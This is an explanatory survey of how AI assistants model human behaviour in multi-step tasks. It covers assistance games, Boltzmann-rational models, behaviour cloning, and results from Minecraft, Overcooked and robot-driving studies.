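# Human models for AI assistants in sequential decisions: prediction, quality of help and computing cost

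## The assistant's planning problem and three measures of a human model

In research on AI assistants, a human model is the assistant's rule for estimating how likely a person is to take each action, given the situation and the person's goal. An assistant that helps with a multi-step task usually needs such a rule, because good help depends on what the person wants and what they will do next. Researchers have proposed models ranging from those of a nearly rational person to neural networks that imitate recorded behaviour, and none has been best on every measure.

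A person is building a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, and has a plan of the house on screen. The assistant is a second player in the same world who cannot see the plan and has to infer from the person's moves what to build. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) turns this task into a test environment that contains every part of the general problem.

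A state consists of a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and the players' positions and inventories. An action is moving, placing a block, breaking a block or doing nothing. There are more than 20,000 actions across all locations and block types, though the rules forbid most of them at any given moment. The goal is the finished house, and there are over $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for any assistant to consider one by one. The two players share one reward, which at each step equals the decrease in the number of block changes still needed to finish the house. A correct placement therefore gives a reward of +1 and an incorrect one −1.

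The assistant can help with some tasks in this world while knowing very little about the plan. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has outlined it. Decorations require more knowledge of the plan, because a wrong guess reduces the reward and someone then has to undo the work.

### The assistance game

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a human and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. It consists of a set of states $S$, action sets $A^H$ and $A^R$ for the human and the assistant, a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for how the state changes, a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, a distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later reward count for less. A random draw at the start fixes the goal $\theta$.

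Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action. The human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ takes the state and the goal as inputs. The assistant policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$ has only the history $h$ of states and actions to go on. Together they earn the expected return

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

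where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. This is the total discounted reward, averaged over all the goals and courses of play that could arise. A best response to a human policy is an assistant policy that makes $J$ as large as possible while the human policy stays fixed.

Letting the human policy depend only on the state and goal is a simplification. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the policy also depends on the assistant's current belief about the goal, since a person who can tell what the assistant believes may act differently.

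### Why a fixed human model gives a POMDP

The definition doesn't specify how the person behaves. One option is to solve for both policies at once. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this joint problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The decision-maker here is an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns the goal. The coordinator must therefore give the human a table with one action for every possible goal, and the number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of goals, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Ten human actions and twenty goals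 already allow $10^{20}$ tables. Malik and colleagues found a way to remove that exponential factor, but the solution still assumes that the two players coordinated perfectly beforehand, which real users have not done.

The more common route is to fix the human policy in advance, that is, to adopt a human model. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment. From the assistant's side, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after its own action is

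$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

Everything on the right is known except the goal $\theta$, which never changes during the task. The assistant therefore faces a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and an optimal solution to that POMDP is a best response to the human model. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe this as a set of ordinary planning problems, one per goal, all with the same states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot observe which. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, list a known human policy among the restrictions that make the general two-agent problem tractable.

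How hard it is to plan assistance depends partly on the person in the model. Fern and colleagues proved that even with a fixed human policy and a world without chance, optimal assistance is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But their proof relies on an unusual person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Most people reveal something about their goal earlier, for example by walking towards a cupboard.

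### One step of the loop

Suppose the assistant in Minecraft considers only two possible goals for the person, building a tower or building a long hall, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The person then places a block beside the previous one. The human model gives this action a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the hall and 0.2 if it is the tower.

The assistant updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

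$$b_{t}(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The products are 0.3 for the hall and 0.1 for the tower, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the hall a probability of 0.75. If the model's probabilities stay the same for the next move, the predicted chance of another sideways block is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

When the assistant then chooses an action, placing a block that belongs in the hall but not the tower has an expected immediate reward of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, against 0 for doing nothing. Before the person's move, the same placement was worth 0. The assistant must also consider what the person may do next. If the person is about to place that block, the assistant would do better to work elsewhere. A second sideways block from the person would raise the probability of the hall to 0.9 and make a larger commitment safe. After the assistant acts,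 the person responds and the loop repeats.

Planning methods differ in how far ahead they search. Fern and colleagues mostly used a shortcut that scores each assistant action under every goal, weights the scores by the current belief, and assumes that all uncertainty about the goal disappears after one step. This takes little compute, but it assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information. Laidlaw and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible action sequences and explores the promising ones further. They could not keep a probability for each of $10^{400}$ possible houses, so they trained a neural network to predict the block type in each cell of the finished house. A separate output of the network predicts the person's next action.

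### Three jobs for one model

The human model enters the loop in three places, and the demands on it are different in each.

The assistant infers the goal by applying Bayes' rule to the human model, working back from the observed action. The update depends on the relative probabilities of that action under different goals. If the model in the example had given 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, the belief would have been the same, because the ratio is still three to one.

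*Forecasting actions.* The assistant also uses the model to predict what the person will do, and here the absolute probabilities matter. With 0.9 and 0.3, the forecast probability of another sideways block would have been 0.75 instead of the 0.5 given by the original numbers, and the assistant might have left the person to build a wall they didn't intend to build. Even a perfect forecast can be useless for inferring the goal. In a block-building task from Lazarski and Fisac, the person first puts down a starting block. Every candidate shape needs one, so the model predicts the move with certainty, and seeing it doesn't change the assistant's belief about the goal.

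*Predicting the response to help.* People accept help, ignore it, undo it or answer the assistant's question, and a model of someone working alone may not predict any of these responses. Fern and colleagues tested a program that suggests three folders when a computer user wants to open or save a file. An earlier version made its suggestions only once. The new version revised them whenever the user ignored them and kept clicking through the folder tree, because it treated the refusal as evidence about which folder the user wanted. With all 226 folders as candidates, this cut the average from 1.32 clicks per request to 1.23. The reduction is modest, and it was measured with a simulated user who takes any suggestion that shortens the path, whereas real users may overlook a good one.

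This third job matters most for conversational assistants. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that decides whether to ask about an ambiguous request or act on it. The assistant draws a possible intent from its belief, simulates the answer a user with that intent would give, updates the belief and scores the best action that would follow. It also simulates acting at once and receiving a correction. It asks only when asking scores higher after a deduction for the burden on the user. If its model of people exaggerated their readiness to correct mistakes, the assistant would tend to act too soon.

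### Three measures

**Prediction accuracy** is how well the model anticipates what people do. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actions people took:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i, \theta_i).$$

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9. A score of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 0.14 for the action taken. If the model gave zero probability to even one action the person took, the score is infinite, so models that consider only some of the options need a correction before scoring.

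The average also depends on whether the people were working alone or with an assistant. Data from people working alone can't be used to test how well a model predicts their responses to help. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant, and scored their models separately on each half.

**Quality of the resulting assistant** measures how much the assistant helps the real person. It is the return $J$ that the assistant earns with that person's policy after planning with the human model's policy. Nobody can write down the real person's policy, so researchers run user studies. Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 participants build the same house under four conditions, in varied order, and counted their actions. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative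 LLM Assistants*, argue that user simulators, language models that play the user's side of a conversation, should be tested in the same way. They trained several assistants that differed only in the simulator and had 283 people compare the results. Such studies are expensive, and many papers substitute simulated people, which makes the score depend on another human model.

**Computing cost** is the computation needed to train the human model, query it for predictions, and plan with it. These steps can happen at very different times. The training settings that Laidlaw and colleagues report come to about eight million time steps of simulated building, and every step requires an action from the human model. If that model runs its own search to pick each action, training takes correspondingly more computation. After training, the assistant's own network predicts the person's actions, and planning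 is limited by how much search fits between two moves, which was around 20 simulations on the graphics card they used.

A small experiment by Fern and colleagues measured both quality of help and computing time. Twelve students crossed a grid of rooms while an assistant tried to open the right doors for them. One version of the assistant updated its model of the person after every trial and simulated that model forward to evaluate each door. It saved 55% of the person's door-opening actions and took 0.056 seconds per decision. A version with a fixed default model saved 51% and took 0.002 seconds. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the person's goal would have saved 78%. The two versions' margins of error overlap, so using about 27 times as much computation may not have improved the help at all, although both versions were too fast for a user to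 notice the difference in speed.

"No model dominates" means that no model is at least as good as every rival on all three measures. This finding covers only the comparisons researchers have run so far, and a better planner could change a ranking. Accuracy and quality of help need not conflict, since an exact model of the person combined with an exact planner would by definition give that person the best possible help. But every model in use is wrong somewhere, and cross-entropy penalizes every misplaced probability, including errors that don't change what the assistant does and so don't make its help any worse.

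### Origins, and five candidate models

Fern and colleagues first described an "assistant POMDP", with the person's goal as the hidden state, in a 2007 conference paper with the same title as their longer 2014 article. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name "hidden-goal Markov decision process" in 2010, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. Both models treat the person as part of the environment. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a player in the game, with a reason to teach. For example, someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee may do better to explain the steps and point out the spare supplies than to make one cup efficiently while the robot watches. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance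 games that the same pair plays repeatedly.

None of this settles what to put in the place of $\pi_H$. There are five main answers:

- Assume that the person is approximately rational, so that better actions are likelier and the model follows from the task itself.
- Learn the model from records of what people did, habits and slips included.
- Model specific human limits, such as short planning horizons or known biases, so that the assistant can tell a mistake from a preference.
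- Model a person who reasons about the assistant and chooses some actions in order to inform it.
- Rely on little or no explicit model, and favour help that pays off under many goals, as digging a foundation does in Minecraft.

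## The case for assuming an approximately rational person

The first candidate needs almost no information about the particular person. It assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goal, and that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Most researchers write this assumption as a single formula, the Boltzmann-rational model.

### The formula and its one parameter

The model gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value:

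$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\right)}$$

Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, if their goal is $\theta$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is at least zero. At zero, the person picks actions at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the best action, and in the limit they always do.

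The odds of a person choosing one action over another are $\exp(\beta\,(Q - Q'))$, so they depend only on the difference in value. With $\beta = 1$, a person is about 7 times as likely to choose an action worth 2 more than its rival, but only 1.1 times as likely to choose one worth 0.1 more. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is meaningless without its reward scale. This is also why, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, researchers cannot work out $\beta$ from people's choices alone. They must also know the reward behind at least some of those choices.

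*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula's exponential from the assumption that a person settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best possible reward by some fixed amount. Many patterns of behaviour fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one with maximum entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about which mistakes the person makes. A larger shortfall gives a smaller $\beta$.

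### Two goals and two actions

Suppose a person has goal A or goal B, each with probability 0.5, and chooses between two actions at every step. One action is worth 1 under goal A and 0 under goal B, and the other is worth the reverse.

With $\beta = 2$, a person with goal A takes the matching action with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, and a person with goal B takes it with probability 0.12. Seeing it once multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e^2$, about 7.4. Seeing it twice brings the odds from even to about 55 to 1, so the assistant's belief in A is 0.98. With $\beta = 0.5$, each action multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and two actions bring the belief to only 0.73. In general, if the person has taken $n$ more actions towards A than towards B, the belief in A is $1/(1+e^{-\beta n})$.

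A wrong $\beta$ therefore makes the assistant too sure or not sure enough. Suppose the person's true $\beta$ is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 2. This person takes the action that doesn't fit their goal 38% of the time. When their first two actions agree, both point to the wrong goal in 27% of cases, but the assistant puts that risk at 2% and may start building something that has to be torn down. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it needs eight actions in the same direction to reach the 98% confidence that two would justify. By then the person may have done most of the work alone.

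Despite this, many researchers never measure $\beta$. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work often fixed it by rule of thumb or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the same habit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train language models on people's choices between answers. In principle, researchers can measure $\beta$ without much difficulty by giving people a known goal, recording what they do, and picking the value that makes their actions most probable. This method requires people to pursue the assigned goal as they would their own.

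### What the model offers an assistant

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, go on to criticise the model, but they state its main attraction fairly. When people really are close to optimal, it predicts them accurately in new environments without much data. A network that imitates recorded behaviour knows only what people did in situations like the recorded ones. The Boltzmann model calculates its predictions from the task, so if someone moves a wall or adds a door, the designer recomputes the values and has a forecast for a room that nobody has ever walked through. (The recomputing isn't always cheap, since $Q$ requires a planning calculation for each goal.)

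A model that assumes an approximately rational person has very few parameters to fit. The designer of a cursor assistant, for example, has to set only a few numbers describing how closely users steer towards their target. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a calibration of this kind on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets.

Other designers use no training data. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves among pedestrians and keeps a joint probability distribution over five values of $\beta$ and a list of places each person might be heading for. If a person walks straight towards one of those places, that destination and a high $\beta$ become more probable. If the person wanders or stops to check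 a phone, a low $\beta$ explains the movement better, and the forecast spreads out. For one pedestrian, a graphics card simulated 8,192 possible walks about 125 times a second. With five people and 21 possible destinations in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the rate fell to 11 times a second, still faster than the robot replanned its route.

Unlike most human models, this one has been demonstrated with real people at real speed. However, Lu and colleagues saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people. Some forecasts passed straight through obstacles because of how the team had defined the value of a step. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for.

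Because the formula includes $\theta$, the assistant can also use Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions, which is called inverse planning. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same method works for much more than task actions, by treating each behavior as a choice from a set of alternatives. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it continue, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. Pushing a robot's arm aside, comparing two options and giving an instruction can be treated the same way, and each updates the same belief. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a language model to score how likely a person with a given goal would be to say what they said, and combines that score with inverse planning from their actions. In household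 and puzzle simulations, the combination identified goals much more accurately than either inverse planning from actions alone or GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time that reads images and text.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places. An inverse planner with one tuned $\beta$ and a count of each walker's past destinations identified the destination correctly 93.1% of the time when given the whole walk. The best neural network, trained on 2,040 walks, was correct 55.6% of the time.

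That gap overstates the formula's advantage, though. The simulated walkers take nearly the shortest path by design, so the planner already had the right model of them. The network also averaged over the whole path, which diluted the information from the last step, when the walker has already arrived. Halfway through the walk, when an assistant could still use the answer to help, the planner was right 34.8% of the time and the network 36.3%.

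### Three robot drivers, 2019

Doering and colleagues had no assistant or robot act on the inferred destinations. An older paper, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), examines how assuming rationality affects a robot that has to act around a person, both when the assumption is right and when it is wrong. Other papers often cite it as Choudhury and colleagues, after the first author of an earlier version.

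A simulated robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated human driver is coming up behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who will make room, because waiting for the human to pass would lose time. To find the better plan, the robot has to predict that its move will change what the human does.

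Swamy and colleagues compared three designs. A model-free robot learned by trial and error which controls earned reward, without any model of the human. A black-box robot trained a neural network to predict the human driver's movements and planned around the predictions. A "theory of mind" robot assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known concerns, such as making progress, keeping to the lane and not hitting anyone, and learned only the weights. This assumption is stricter than the Boltzmann model because it allows the driver no random mistakes. Both robots that predicted the human began with data of the human driving alone.

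In the first test, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind design assumed. The robot using that design attempted the merge before it had any interaction data, because its model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would brake. The black-box network had been trained only on data of the human driving on an empty road, so it predicted no reaction, and its robot stayed behind and let the human pass.

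More data did not always help. Records of the human driving near a robot at constant speed improved the theory-of-mind robot but not the black-box one. Letting the black-box robot gather its own experience didn't help because it never tried to merge, so its data had no examples of drivers braking for it. It caught up only when the researchers gave it examples from the ideal merging strategy, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

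The researchers then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that violated the assumption. One version had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, another panicked when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot still performed better at first with all eight versions. With enough data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but did not surpass it.

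Part of that result was luck. The robots' planner looked only a few steps ahead. With the aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged, and merging happened to work out well over a longer period than the planner considered. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black-box model would usually perform better eventually, given enough data of the right kind. All the humans were also simulated, and most of the altered ones still had roughly the concerns included in the theory-of-mind model. The early lead is more believable because it has a clear cause. Even a rough idea of what drivers want lets a robot predict reactions it has never observed.

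### Rational behaviour as a starting point

A designer can get some of that early advantage without committing to the formula. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, note that an untrained neural network has random weights and spreads its probability widely over the possible actions, so in effect it predicts that people act at random. In most tasks people are much closer to optimal than to random, so Yang and colleagues start the network from approximately optimal behavior instead.

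They tested the idea in Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, as many times as they can in 400 time steps. They trained a network to play well by having it control both cooks across a huge range of kitchen layouts. Starting from those weights, they then trained it on records of human play using behaviour cloning (ordinary supervised imitation). Because the network could already make soup, it only had to learn from the records how people fall short. In a variant, they changed only the network's last layer in this second stage.

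The records came from one game in each of 40 kitchens, and half of them were for training. On five other kitchens, a network that learned from the same records but started from random weights delivered no soups. The networks that started from weights trained for good play did deliver soups and came much closer to the human score.

The two kinds of network had almost identical cross-entropy. Human players wait on about 55% of time steps because the game runs faster than they can act, so the plain network scored well by predicting "wait" too often. Prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem to a designer.

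Assistants trained to partner the improved human models earned the most reward in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a slim margin. An assistant trained with the plain network did worse than one trained only with a copy of itself, which amounts to assuming a perfect human. Yang and colleagues conclude that without a good human model, assuming optimal play is a reasonable fallback in this game. They add that Overcooked may be a special case because people playing it are mostly slow, and their strategy is much like the optimal player's.

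This study also used simulated people, with some settings fitted to real play. It gives good evidence that the method saves data, but it doesn't show that real partners would notice a better assistant.

### The objection that people are not noisy optimisers

The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, so once the goal and the situation are fixed, past actions don't affect its predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. B is the shortest, but the commuter takes A four days in a row. If the assistant knows that the goal is to get to the office quickly, the model still predicts B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. But people have habits and repeat their mistakes, and an assistant that is still unsure of the goal may mistake a habit for a preference.

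This makes predictions much less accurate. Laidlaw and Dragan found that the Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing on recorded games between real people in three Overcooked kitchens. Reward-based models also did poorly in the Minecraft task used by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues.

People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning or exploration. With a fixed $\beta$ and fixed values, it predicts that a beginner will be as error-prone in the hundredth round as in the first.

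A system that is good at a task may still be bad at predicting the people who do it. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a benchmark first released as CogJev, tested this on classic psychology experiments. In one of them, Mouselab, people face a branching set of routes with hidden rewards and can pay to uncover rewards one at a time before choosing a route. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose language model, did this nearly perfectly, earning 17.40 on average where uncovering everything would have earned 17.55. But it predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing, with a cross-entropy of 2.464 against 1.634. It typically gave a probability of about 9% to the action a person took, while guessing would have given about 20%.

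Hou points out that people paid for every reward they uncovered, while the model uncovered them for free. That is why the model uncovered 15.5 per round, and a person who stopped after a few may have been spending their money well. The result shows that a model's high score under slightly different incentives is poor evidence that it models people well, but not that people plan badly. A Boltzmann model that included the price of uncovering rewards might have predicted people's choices quite well.

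In the other tasks that Hou scored for both skill and prediction of people, greater skill sometimes came with better prediction, but not always. In a card-sorting task whose rule keeps changing, the most accurate of the seven open models, Nox, predicted people worse than uniform guessing did. In a task about choosing between two uncertain options, the same model was best at both playing and predicting.

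### What a simple model can still do

A defender of the Boltzmann model can accept nearly all of this. When there are few records, the alternative is often a network that has learned to predict "wait", and a crude model can outperform that network even if its assumptions are false.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well a single number, $\beta$, can account for people's irrationality. They simulated people with systematic biases and estimated $\beta$ from only twenty responses, five for each of four known goals. For short-sighted people, and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, the assistant inferred what they wanted more accurately with the fitted $\beta$ than with the default of 1. A low $\beta$ helps by keeping the assistant from reading too much into any single action. The fit didn't help with over-optimistic people, who plan as if good outcomes were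 more likely than they are. In many cases, the fitted model also did much worse than one given the exact bias.

In a small study with seven real people, fitting $\beta$ improved the inferred goals when participants had to steer with slippery controls. When they only had to say which of two paths was better, they made so few mistakes that fitting $\beta$ made no difference.

A single $\beta$ can't do anything about the commuter's habit, however low it goes. Laidlaw and Dragan's own solution keeps the assumption of approximate rationality but applies it to whole policies, so that a person is likelier to have a way of behaving the more reward it earns:

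$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, J(\pi)\right),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Always taking route A is slightly worse than always taking B, so it begins with a somewhat lower probability. After four mornings on route A, Bayes' rule has moved most of the belief to policies that take A, and the model predicts A for the fifth.

This version predicted real Overcooked players nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's play, on the same games where the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance. It used no human data in advance and adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. Assistants trained on it also did consistently better with a simulated human partner than assistants trained on the ordinary formula.

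The method needs less human data but more computation. Because there are too many possible policies to list, Laidlaw and Dragan trained one network to generate good policies and a second to keep them varied, then simulated thousands of games to train a third to make the predictions. The designer must also be able to write down what the player is trying to achieve, which is easy when the goal is to deliver soup but much harder for most tasks people want help with.

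## The case for learning the model from records of people

People form habits, hesitate and bump into each other in narrow kitchens. A model that works out behaviour from the task alone predicts little of this. A designer with records of people doing the task can instead train a network to reproduce what they did, without modelling their reasons. The usual method is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning, which Yang and colleagues used.

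### From recordings to a policy

Learning the model starts with recordings of people doing the task, each split into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it. A neural network takes a situation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy on the recorded pairs, which raises the probability it assigns to the actions people took. To simulate a person, the designer enters a situation, samples an action from the network's probabilities, updates the situation to reflect that action, and repeats.

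Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a model of human players on very little data. They built Overcooked-AI, the cooking game that Yang and colleagues later used, and recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. Their network had two layers of 64 units. They gave it a short list of hand-picked facts, such as where the nearest onion and the other player were, so that it would generalise from so few games. They also discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, so the clone imitates fairly competent players.

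If people have different goals, each record also needs a label for the goal, because the human policy takes the goal as an input. In Overcooked everyone wants to make soup, and in Minecraft Laidlaw and colleagues showed their subjects which house to build, so the goals were known. Everyday records seldom have such labels, so someone has to guess the goals afterwards.

### Why the history helps

A clone given only the present situation averages over everyone in the records. Suppose half the recorded cooks always start a new soup in the top pot and half always use the bottom one. Whenever both pots are empty, a clone without memory gives each pot a probability of 0.5. A clone given the game so far also begins at 0.5, but after the first soup it can predict the cook's pot almost with certainty. Over ten soups, the average cross-entropy per choice is 0.69 for the first clone and about 0.07 for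 the second.

The difference also matters when the clone stands in for the person during the assistant's training. Without memory, the clone switches pots at random, so the assistant practises with a partner that does something none of the recorded cooks did.

In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, predicted people's behaviour better than a network that saw only the current state. They explain that each person's behaviour depends on their own past, and that a network with memory can also infer from someone's first moves whether they are a skilled builder or a slow one. Laidlaw and Dragan's model of the commuter adapts in a similar way, but it starts from the reward, whereas the recurrent network learns the pattern from data.

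### How small errors compound

A clone can predict single actions well and still behave strangely when it acts for a long time. Its training data contains only situations that people got into. Once it acts on its own predictions, a mistake may lead to a situation that isn't in the records, where its next prediction is worse.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and is completely lost after its first error. The expected number of lost steps in a task of $T$ steps is

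$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\, T^2 \quad \text{when } \epsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

With one error per thousand steps, the clone loses on average about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. If errors did not affect later steps, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

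Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound, up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, and propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The designer lets the clone act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the records, retrains the clone and repeats. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could have recovered quickly from a mistake. Using DAgger for a human model means bringing people back and asking about situations they didn't get themselves into. Their answers may differ from what they would really do.

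*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the logarithmic loss, which cross-entropy uses, the total shortfall can grow only in proportion to $T$ without any new questions to the expert. For this to hold, the network must be able to represent the expert's true policy, and the expert must act deterministically and use one rule throughout. If the expert's actions are partly random, squared growth can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. People's actions are partly random, and a small network with a few dozen inputs almost certainly can't represent them exactly.

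How much a clone's errors matter depends on how the assistant uses it. An assistant working with a live person can give the clone that person's real history before every forecast, so one wrong forecast doesn't affect the next. When a designer trains an assistant against a simulated person for hundreds of steps, the errors compound. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft clones built less of the house than real people did, which the researchers attributed to compounding errors. They got the clones closer to the human pace by adding a search for reward (a method called piKL). Carroll and colleagues' simulated cooks sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

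### The Overcooked study, 2019

By 2019, programs trained mainly against copies of themselves had become very strong at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this kind of training, called self-play, would produce good partners for people.

The argument starts from the difference between a contest and a shared task. In a contest, a program that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain when the real opponent makes a mistake. In one example, it chooses a move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 because the human errs. In a shared task, expecting a perfect partner is risky. The program chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner makes the best move, but the partner makes a different one and both get 1, the lowest possible score.

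The test compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained within a small population of artificial partners, and agents trained with the cloned human. In most kitchens, the agents in the last group began with self-play and switched gradually to the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

In simulation, a second clone trained on the other half of the records stood in for a real person. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with this stand-in. They struggled to match even an assistant that was itself a clone. The agents trained with the cloned human did better than both the self-play agents and the clone assistant.

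Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than pairs of people had scored together. Averaged over kitchens, its lead over each of the other kinds was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

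Carroll and colleagues traced some of the difference to specific behaviors. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

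The lead over self-play is less secure than the headline result suggests. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the player seemed to be toying with the agent instead of cooking. When they restored the uncooperative games, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the lead over population training remained significant. People also learned to work around an inflexible self-play agent, which the cloned stand-in could not do. This probably explains why the gap shrank with real partners.

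A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents trained in a population failed in much the same way. But that population had only three members, all with the same network design, so it was a weak test of what more varied artificial partners could do.

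They also showed how a clone can do harm. In two kitchens, they tested a planner that searched ahead, assuming its partner would do exactly what a model predicted. The planner did well with the correct model of the stand-in. With the clone, which was only slightly wrong, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed the randomness from both players to make the search feasible, so neither did anything to break the loop.

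### Simulated users for chatbots

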